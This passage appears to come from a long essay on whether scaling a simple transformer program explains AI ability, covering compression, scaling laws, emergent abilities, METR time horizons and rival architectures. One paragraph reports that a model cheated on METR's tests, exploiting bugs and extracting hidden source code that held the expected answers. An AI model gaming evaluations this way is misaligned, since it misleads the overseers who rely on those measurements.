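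This costs very little when the two networks nearly agree. Suppose the student gives two possible next tokens 50% each, while the teacher gives them 60% and 40%. Sending one particular token would cost 1 bit. Making the student's samples follow the teacher's probabilities costs only about

$$0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.03 \text{ bits}$$

plus a small overhead that becomes negligible over a large batch.

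In tests with 100 million weights, the prequential code was longer than the raw weights, and the new code used ten to a hundred times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the new code needed close to one bit per weight. It also needed fewer bits for a larger network than for a smaller one with the same loss, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a network has learned.

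At one bit per weight, a billion-weight model would take about 125 megabytes, more than ten thousand times the size of Karpathy's file. That size favours the objection, but it is an upper limit, since a better encoding might be shorter. It is also the size of the student model, which only approximates the teacher.

### What good compression shows

Compression is strong evidence of real regularities, because random data is very unlikely to compress much. There are fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than $n-k$ bits, so fewer than one in $2^k$ of all $n$-bit strings can shrink by more than $k$ bits. Saving 100 bits on random letters would be nearly impossible, and the names example saves over 200,000 bits after counting the length of the program. Memorizing names can't explain the saving, because the sender encodes each name before the network trains on it.

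It is much weaker evidence of general intelligence, because a compressor can be good at one kind of data and useless at others. The small transformer in the table had learned a great deal about Wikipedia, but it more than doubled the size of images and speech.

Total size can also hide the abilities people care about most. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult inference, and a network improves the probability it gives the right answer from 1/32 to 1. That saves five bits on each such token but only 0.0005 bits per token on average, while the whole text might take three bits per token. Two models could therefore compress a library almost equally well but differ greatly in their ability to follow a proof. Compressing a fixed text also doesn't test whether a system can act, or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar task, which is what Chollet means by intelligence.

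### Changing only the data

Another way to test the objection is to keep the program fixed and change the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this with elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell from its own value and its two neighbours' values. There are only 256 possible rules, so eight bits can specify one. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps.

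Under rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the loss dropped quickly and there was nothing more to learn. Under rule 30, which produces apparent chaos, the networks made no progress. Under rule 54, which produces complicated but partly predictable patterns, the loss kept falling as the researchers added compute. The training code was the same each time, and the programs that generated the data differed by a few bits.

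Even the order of the data matters. In another experiment, each training example was a chess game, written either as the moves followed by the final board or as the final board followed by the moves. Both versions contain the same information. With the board first, the networks had a higher loss but learned more structure by the paper's estimate, perhaps because they had to infer how the position could have arisen.

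Qiu and colleagues used their code to compare what a network learned from five billion tokens of different kinds. It learned almost nothing from random strings or trivially repeating ones. It learned a substantial amount from images and the most from text, even though the images were harder to predict. That may partly explain why text has been such a productive source of general abilities.

Selection also matters within ordinary web text. In 2024 the company Hugging Face released FineWeb, a collection of about 15 trillion tokens of web pages, and FineWeb-Edu, the 1.3 trillion of those tokens that an automatic grader rated most educational. Its researchers trained the same network, with under two billion weights, separately on 350 billion tokens from each. FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, from 33% to 37%. Guessing gets 25%,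 so the margin over guessing grew by half. On ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's benchmark, the score rose from 46% to 57%. Some of these gains may come from pages that resemble exam material, and they may not carry over to every kind of task. Nanochat's largest single time saving also came from changing the training text.

### Algorithms that nobody wrote

Training data can supply procedures as well as facts. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argued that enough data pushes a network from memorizing answers towards learning the procedure that produces them. A table of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries and would take over a megabyte. A procedure for adding digits and carrying takes a few lines and also works for longer numbers. Memorizing takes less space if the training text contains only a few sums, but the procedure takes less once there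 are millions. This was mainly a theoretical argument in 2020, and researchers have since found specific procedures inside trained networks.

The best-known example is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and other researchers at Anthropic studied in 2022. It continues a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions a character called Vialan Jaire, and many pages later the network reads "Vialan" again. To keep the example simple, treat each name as one token. Two attention heads in different layers work together:

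1. In an earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies information about the token there. The position of "Jaire" now holds the information "the token before this was Vialan".
2. In a later layer, the query at the second "Vialan" matches keys with that information. It finds the position of "Jaire" and copies "Jaire" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

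This works even for random token sequences that never appeared in training, so it is a general procedure and not a stored phrase. The procedure requires two layers, so Karpathy's one-layer network can't use it.

Olsson and her colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when networks also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer networks improved in the same way. Disabling the heads in small networks removed much of this ability. The evidence for large models is weaker because it mostly shows only that the two changes happen at the same time.

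Text often repeats itself, and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss was enough to produce a mechanism that uses this repetition. The training program doesn't describe the mechanism, and no document in the training data has to describe it. Finzi and colleagues cite induction heads as an example of a part that a network can reuse on seemingly unrelated data.

### Complexity that comes from neither code nor data

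AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, is a difficult case for the objection. It learned only from the rules and from games against itself, and it plays better than any person. Its weights take up megabytes, but their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny because a short program can state the rules, the learning method and the seed.

Finzi and colleagues argue that Kolmogorov complexity is misleading here because it ignores how much computation is needed. With unlimited computing power, one could regenerate the weights from the rules, so the weights would contain almost nothing new. For anyone with limited computing power, having the rules is very different from having the result of thousands of hours of self-play.

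The alternative they propose, *epiplexity*, counts only programs that finish within a time limit $T$. Among these, they take the program $P^*$ with the shortest combined description of itself and the data $X$:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\Big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}$$

The epiplexity is the length of $P^*$, and the second term measures what still looks random. In practice, Finzi and his colleagues search only among neural networks, so their figures are estimates and depend on how well those networks learn. Rule 30's output has low epiplexity because the networks found no pattern they could use. Rule 54's output has much more, even though Rule 54 isn't any longer than Rule 30.

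AlphaZero shows that a short program can produce great skill through computation alone, so complexity in the weights doesn't have to come from complexity in the data. But a computer can simulate chess perfectly and use the rules to determine who won. Nobody has a short program that simulates biology or a lawsuit accurately enough to practise on in the same way. Language models get much of their knowledge of such subjects from text. Where a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning adds some skill through practice, as in AlphaZero.

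### People inherit knowledge too

Defenders of the short program can also point out that people rely on what others have worked out. A child who learns long division in a few weeks is using a method that took many generations to develop. Antikythera's *Transformers*, a chapter of an online book on intelligence, argues that languages can change much faster than genes and become far more complex than any instinct because people learn them and pass them on. If we excluded knowledge taken from others when judging ability, we would have to exclude most of what an educated adult can do.

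This is a good answer to the claim that a language model's abilities aren't real because they came from data. It is a less convincing defence of the short program, because people also created the culture they inherit, over thousands of years and without an earlier written record to learn from. A transformer trained on that record has shown that it can absorb the results, which is different from producing them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since no single person built human culture either, but a population did. People also learn from far less text than a language model does, and they start from a genome, which is a fairly short description.

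Claim D, that some short program would suffice, therefore has two versions. In one, the program gets everything people have written, and in the other it gets only an environment to act in, as early humans did. Anyone building AI today can rely on the first version, because the text already exists. The success of language models supports the first version but provides little evidence about the second. AlphaZero supports the second, but so far only in worlds as simple as a board game.

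## What has happened when the same program was scaled up?

The first GPT, from 2018, had 117 million weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Few researchers in 2018 expected growth on that scale to be worth the money, but some did and wrote down their reasons before most of the results came in.

### The bet on size

Amodei wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, and he told Patel in February 2026 that he still believes it. He argued in it that clever techniques matter very little and about seven other things matter a lot. The first five are the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working as the network grows. The sixth and seventh concern numerical stability, which keeps the calculation from breaking down in a very large network.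 Karpathy's file already has a simple objective (the loss) and a simple stabilizer (the rescaling of the sixteen numbers). The other items are resources, or settings for how much of them to use.

Amodei credits the breadth of the data about as much as size. GPT-1 learned mostly from literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and it began to pick up tasks that nobody had trained it for. He recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern, though badly, by doing a rough linear regression.

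In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argued that chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision all followed the same pattern. Researchers first built human knowledge of the subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but methods that contained less knowledge and used more computation later overtook these programs. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper, such as search and learning.

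The essay doesn't mention language models, though people often cite it in support of scaling them, and it doesn't claim that any particular program will be enough. The winning method varied: deep search in chess, search combined with self-play in Go, and statistical models and later deep learning in speech. So the history supports claim D, that some short program would suffice, more than claim C, that this one will. Sutton also wants agents that can make discoveries, not ones that "contain what we have discovered". A network trained on trillions of words of human writing is at least partly the second kind.

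Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis predicts that scaling up will also lead to general intelligence. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he admitted that he had expected the gains to tail off by about 100 billion weights. GPT-3 was well past that size, and the gains had not tailed off.

### What the scaling laws say

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers of different sizes and found that the loss followed simple formulas, some of which held over more than seven factors of ten. With enough text and training time, a network with $N$ weights has a loss of about

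$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Doubling $N$ multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076} \approx 0.95$, whether the network is small or large. Its shape mattered little within broad limits, so a deep, narrow network did about as well as a shallow, wide one with the same number of weights.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on more weights. GPT-3 fits that advice, with fewer than two training tokens per weight. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 networks and disagreed. They found that weights and text should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight. They fitted the formula

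$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for having too few weights, and the third is the penalty for having seen too little text. Their constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens,

$$L \approx 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

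DeepMind's earlier model Gopher used nearly as much compute as Chinchilla, but on 280 billion weights and only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a smaller penalty for size (0.052) but a larger one for text (0.251), for a total predicted loss of 1.99. In line with that prediction, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher, with a quarter of the weights.

The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and unlimited text. Some of it is unavoidable, because a sentence that begins "She opened the" could continue with "door", "window" or "letter". An $E$ of 1.69 means that even the ideal predictor would be about as uncertain as someone guessing evenly among five or six tokens. This value is the level at which a fitted curve flattens out, not a measurement, and it applies only to that collection of text and that way of dividing it into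 tokens.

The estimate is also fragile. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from a graph in the DeepMind paper and found that the published constants fit them poorly. Their own fit has $a = 0.348$, $b = 0.366$ and a higher floor.

| Loss for Chinchilla | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, $E$ | 1.690 | 1.817 |
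| Too few weights | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Too little text | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The totals nearly match, but the remaining distance to the floor shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16. That distance is how much further prediction can improve, and the estimate of it changes by more than a third depending on how one fits the curve. With either set of constants, ten times the compute, divided well between weights and text, removes roughly a third of the remaining distance.

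Developers have since moved away from 20 tokens per weight. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company with millions of users also pays for every answer, and a smaller network is cheaper to run. In 2024, Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight. The ratio is ambiguous for mixtures of experts: DeepSeek-V4-Pro had about 21 tokens per weight if all its weights count, and about 670 if only the active ones do. The formula has a single $N$, which doesn't distinguish total from active weights. It also treats all text as equally good, which the FineWeb-Edu experiment showed it isn't.

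### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 comes close to an experiment on claim B, because OpenAI multiplied the number of weights by more than a hundred and left the architecture almost unchanged. But GPT-3 also trained on much more text from more sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 by Tom Brown and colleagues (2020), gives a better-controlled comparison of eight networks, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, each trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text.

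The main change was in how well networks learned from examples in the prompt, the text given to the model. Suppose a prompt reads "4512 → 2154, 9037 → 7309, 6182 →". The rule is to reverse the digits, so the answer is 2816. A network that can work this out has learned a small task by processing the examples, without any change to its weights. Brown and colleagues found that larger networks gained more from such examples than smaller ones did.

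Arithmetic shows how uneven the gains were. Given a few solved examples, the largest network got essentially all two-digit additions right and about 80% of three-digit ones. The next largest, with 13 billion weights, got only about half of the two-digit additions right and almost none of the longer ones. Memorization doesn't explain this well, because the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. But the procedure the largest network learned was unreliable, since it got fewer than one in ten five-digit additions right.

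GPT-3 scored 49%, no better than chance, on one test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "river bank" and "savings bank".

Branwen thinks GPT-2 was too small to learn from examples, but Amodei's memory of the house prices suggests the ability was already present in a weak form. The results from the eight networks fit Amodei's account better, because the benefit of examples grew with size. *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out that the usual language benchmarks of the time gave little hint of how flexible GPT-3 would be.

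This is strong evidence for claim B as it stood in 2020. Arithmetic and following examples both improved greatly with size, though nobody added a module for either. But GPT-3 couldn't find and fix a bug in a large program, and the systems that can do so have had a lot of other training.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

OpenAI said in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from networks trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It had much less success predicting what GPT-4 would be able to do. As with compression, rare but important abilities can have little effect on the average loss.

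In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) argued that some abilities can't be forecast from smaller models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of tasks on which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. One was the word-meaning test that GPT-3 had failed. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, finally beat chance on it.

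In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the jump often comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Each token right | Whole answer right |
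|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A steady improvement in the left column looks like a sudden breakthrough in the right one. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jump mostly disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in one large set of benchmarks showed up under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

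Their explanation probably covers most of the published cases, but not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted test scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. On some tests, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Induction heads also form quite abruptly during training.

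Smooth progress per token is also less reassuring than it may sound. A program with one wrong line may not run, so its user cares about the right-hand column. Scoring with partial credit can reveal an ability before it becomes useful, but only if someone thinks to test for it.

### Four years of OpenAI's loss

Until November 2026, leading developers published almost nothing about their recent models' pre-training loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, then reported the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. Pachocki reports log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss, $L$. The percentages in the table are $e^{-L}$, roughly the probability that each model typically assigned to the correct next token.

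| Base model | Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | useful chains of thought |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | new results in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

OpenAI concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at the next level but doesn't know what they will be.

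In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems helping with the work.

The newsletter writer TheZvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same loss, even though they are almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of claim B, because OpenAI's products improved enormously in those years while loss, the quantity that the scaling laws predict,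 hardly improved.

The graph could overstate or understate progress. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wants to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much of the recent drop came from scale and how much from better methods. Putting more code in the training text could also lower the loss on code without an equal gain elsewhere. The loss per token also depends on how long the tokens are. If a model's total penalty on 1,000 characters is 250, its loss is 1.0 with four-character tokens and 1.25 with five-character ones, although its predictions are equally good. TheZvi notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might hide some progress in the slow years. He also mentions the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape is an artifact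 of measurement, but doubts it.

Microsoft has since used the same code and the same tokens to measure a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What models can do at the end of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then gives the same tasks to the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which the model would succeed half the time. By METR's figures, the horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 and nine seconds for GPT-3. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.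 Since 2024 it has doubled about every four months.

A model can't necessarily be left alone for as long as its time horizon. In early 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% reliability but about one hour for 80%. A correction later lowered the first figure to about 12 hours. Long tasks are also scarce. Of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

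Models have also started to cheat on tests. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, reports new measurements with much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Results on judgment were weaker. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none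 of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

Models score lower on ordinary work than on benchmarks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes OpenAI's measurements of its agents on tasks that its researchers assigned. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The horizon on these tasks was therefore at most a few hours, while models had been reaching 12 hours on METR's tasks. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may reflect changes in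 which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures like these from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is widening. He is right that a 12-hour horizon on tidy tasks doesn't carry over to office work. But the success rate on OpenAI's short tasks doubled in seven months, and the rate on its longer tasks nearly tripled.

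The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates an ability $C$ for each model, and a difficulty $D$ and a steepness $s$ for each benchmark, so that the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(C-D)}}$$

This lets us compare an old model with a new one even when they took different tests, as long as other models link the two sets of tests. GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-5 about 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra first with 166. Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone, but 164 on software, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch estimates that the leading models have recently gained 14 points a year, and OpenAI's own version of the index gives 16.4 since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских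 задач* (2026). The units are arbitrary, so a steady 14 points a year doesn't mean that intelligence itself grows steadily.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and the last remaining problem was solved soon afterwards, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 in Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43. But corrections of that size can't explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

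More impressive results may have followed since then. TheZvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. A newsletter report isn't enough to establish such a claim. The proof is reportedly written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so other mathematicians can mostly verify it by running the checker and confirming that the theorem is stated correctly.

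Models still have plenty of room to improve on harder benchmarks. The best model scores only 12% on *GDPx*, a benchmark that Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built from work in fields such as chip design, law and biology.

### How much of this is scale?

These trends all reflect better data, better algorithms and more post-training as well as larger networks, so they only partly support claim B. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks targets those same abilities. The Epoch index also rose by 24 points over roughly the years when OpenAI's base loss hardly changed.

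Some of the recent speed may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the doubling time will lengthen once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of compute. A company can multiply a small budget by ten in a year, but it can't keep doing that once the budget is half of its total spending.

The most direct evidence about causes comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but called that share very uncertain.

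Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the conclusion but grants that the public models alone could show a single jump in ability followed by the old rate of progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends partly on unreleased models. But if METR is right, the newest progress comes more from changing the program faster than from running the same program on more chips.

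### Text, chips, power and money

The table gives rough estimates of the resources needed to scale the program further, for pre-training runs of three sizes. The estimates assume 20 tokens per weight, H100 chips running for 100 days at the speed nanochat achieves, 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, and three dollars per chip per hour.

| Compute | Text | Chips | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
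| 10²⁵ FLOP (about DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 6 trillion tokens | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | $20 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 58 trillion tokens | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | $2 billion |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 580 trillion tokens | 29 million | 40 gigawatts | $200 billion |

The training run in the last row would use more electricity than the United Kingdom does on average. Newer chips do several times as much work per watt, so the real figures should be lower, but probably not a hundred times lower. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch judged that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be technically feasible by 2030 if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. They expected electric power and chip supply to be the tightest limits.

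Text may run short earlier. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure already allows for training on good text more than once. The training run in the last row would need nearly twice as much. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, about a seventh of the estimated supply. Developers can add images, video, model-written text, and practice on tasks with checkable results. These may work as well as human text or better, but Hoffmann's constants can't predict the result because they describe ordinary human text.

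If the formula held, going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁹ FLOP would close at least three quarters of the gap between the loss and its floor. Neither version of the fit shows whether that would be enough for human-level intelligence. OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is for its own code, and Pachocki expects small reductions in loss near the floor to bring larger gains in ability.

METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. According to Infobae, METR had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

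## Would another simple architecture have done as well?

The scaling laws in the previous section describe transformers. If other short programs improve just as steadily with more weights, text and compute, the transformer may have been only the first good design that people scaled up. If they don't, the details of the transformer's 200 lines matter a great deal.

### What an LSTM lacks

The obvious rival is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from 1997 that was the standard choice for language before the transformer. Each layer carries a list of numbers, the memory $c$, and updates it at every token:

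$$c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot g_t \qquad\qquad h_t = o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is new content, and $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates between 0 and 1. They control how much old memory to keep, how much new content to add, and how much of the memory to pass on as the output $h_t$. The network computes all four from the current token and the previous output, $h_{t-1}$.

An LSTM has to train one token at a time because each step depends on $h_{t-1}$. A text of 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 steps in a row, while a transformer layer handles all the positions together.

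Processing many positions at once suits GPUs because loading a weight from memory takes far longer than using it. An H100 can do about 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to load one byte. Each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a network that handles one token at a time does about one operation per byte and uses less than 1% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. A program that processes 1,024 positions at once can load each weight once and use it for all of them. An LSTM can get some of the same benefit by training on hundreds of texts side by side, but each step still can't start until the previous one finishes.

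The other difference is access to earlier tokens. In an LSTM, information about the first token has to survive every later update. If the gate $f$ averages 0.99, then $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.004\%$ of the original entry is left after 1,000 tokens. Attention reads the first token's key and value directly, however far back they are.

Kaplan and colleagues saw this effect in 2020 when they trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text with the same context length. The LSTMs matched transformers with the same number of weights on tokens near the start of a text, but fell behind on later tokens, where more preceding text was available.

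Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the gap changes with compute $C$. They trained networks of between 1.6 million and 29 million weights and fitted the part of the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. If we set the two formulas equal, the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with compute $C$ grows as $C^{0.093/0.067} \approx C^{1.39}$, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the ratio between them by about $10^{0.39} \approx 2.4$.

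The comparison may be a little unfair to the LSTM. Its training followed a 2017 recipe that passed gradients back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer could attend across 128. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

### Other designs in 2022 and 2023

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures by training more than 100 networks, with between 15 million and 40 billion weights, on the same text. The table shows five of the architectures. The smallest versions have 16 to 27 million weights, and the large ones have 700 million to 1 billion. SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tests.

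| Architecture | Loss, smallest | Loss, large | SuperGLUE score, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 1.61 | 78.3 |
| Transformer with several output softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.56 | 79.7 |
| Evolved Transformer (attention and convolutions) | 2.45 | 1.62 | 77.1 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 1.76 | 65.6 |
| Performer (an early linear attention) | 2.88 | 2.16 | 52.4 |

The convolutional network had almost the same loss as the transformer at the smallest size, but it was well behind at the large size and scored nearly 13 points lower on SuperGLUE. The ordinary transformer improved fastest with scale overall, although other designs beat it at particular sizes.

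On pictures, by contrast, convolutional networks have matched transformers. Many researchers had believed that vision transformers, which treat patches of a picture as tokens, were better once there was enough data. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on a huge collection of labelled images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's chips. After further training on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, the networks matched the published results of vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computing. The best one classified 90.4% of the test images correctly.

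*Scaling MLPs* (2023) went further and dropped both convolutions and attention. The resulting network has very little inductive bias for pictures, which means it has almost no built-in assumptions about them. It would learn just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way. With enough scale it still performed surprisingly well, though it did best when more of the compute went into extra examples.

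So attention isn't necessary for scaling in general. It may matter more for text because a picture has a fixed size, while a text can refer back to any of thousands of earlier words.

All of these results are dated. The Performer's poor results, for example, are weak evidence about the linear attention that developers use today, and newer recurrent networks have fixed one of the LSTM's two problems.

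### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM are the best known of these newer networks. In the versions that researchers have scaled up, the gates don't depend on the layer's previous output. In its simplest form the update is $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + u_t$, and the program can compute every $f_t$ and $u_t$ in advance. Two updates in a row then combine into one of the same form:

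$$c_{t+1} = (f_{t+1}f_t)\,c_{t-1} + (f_{t+1}u_t + u_{t+1})$$

The program can combine neighbouring updates into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. This lets it process 1,024 tokens in about ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. But the memory still has a fixed size, so these networks cannot directly access earlier tokens.

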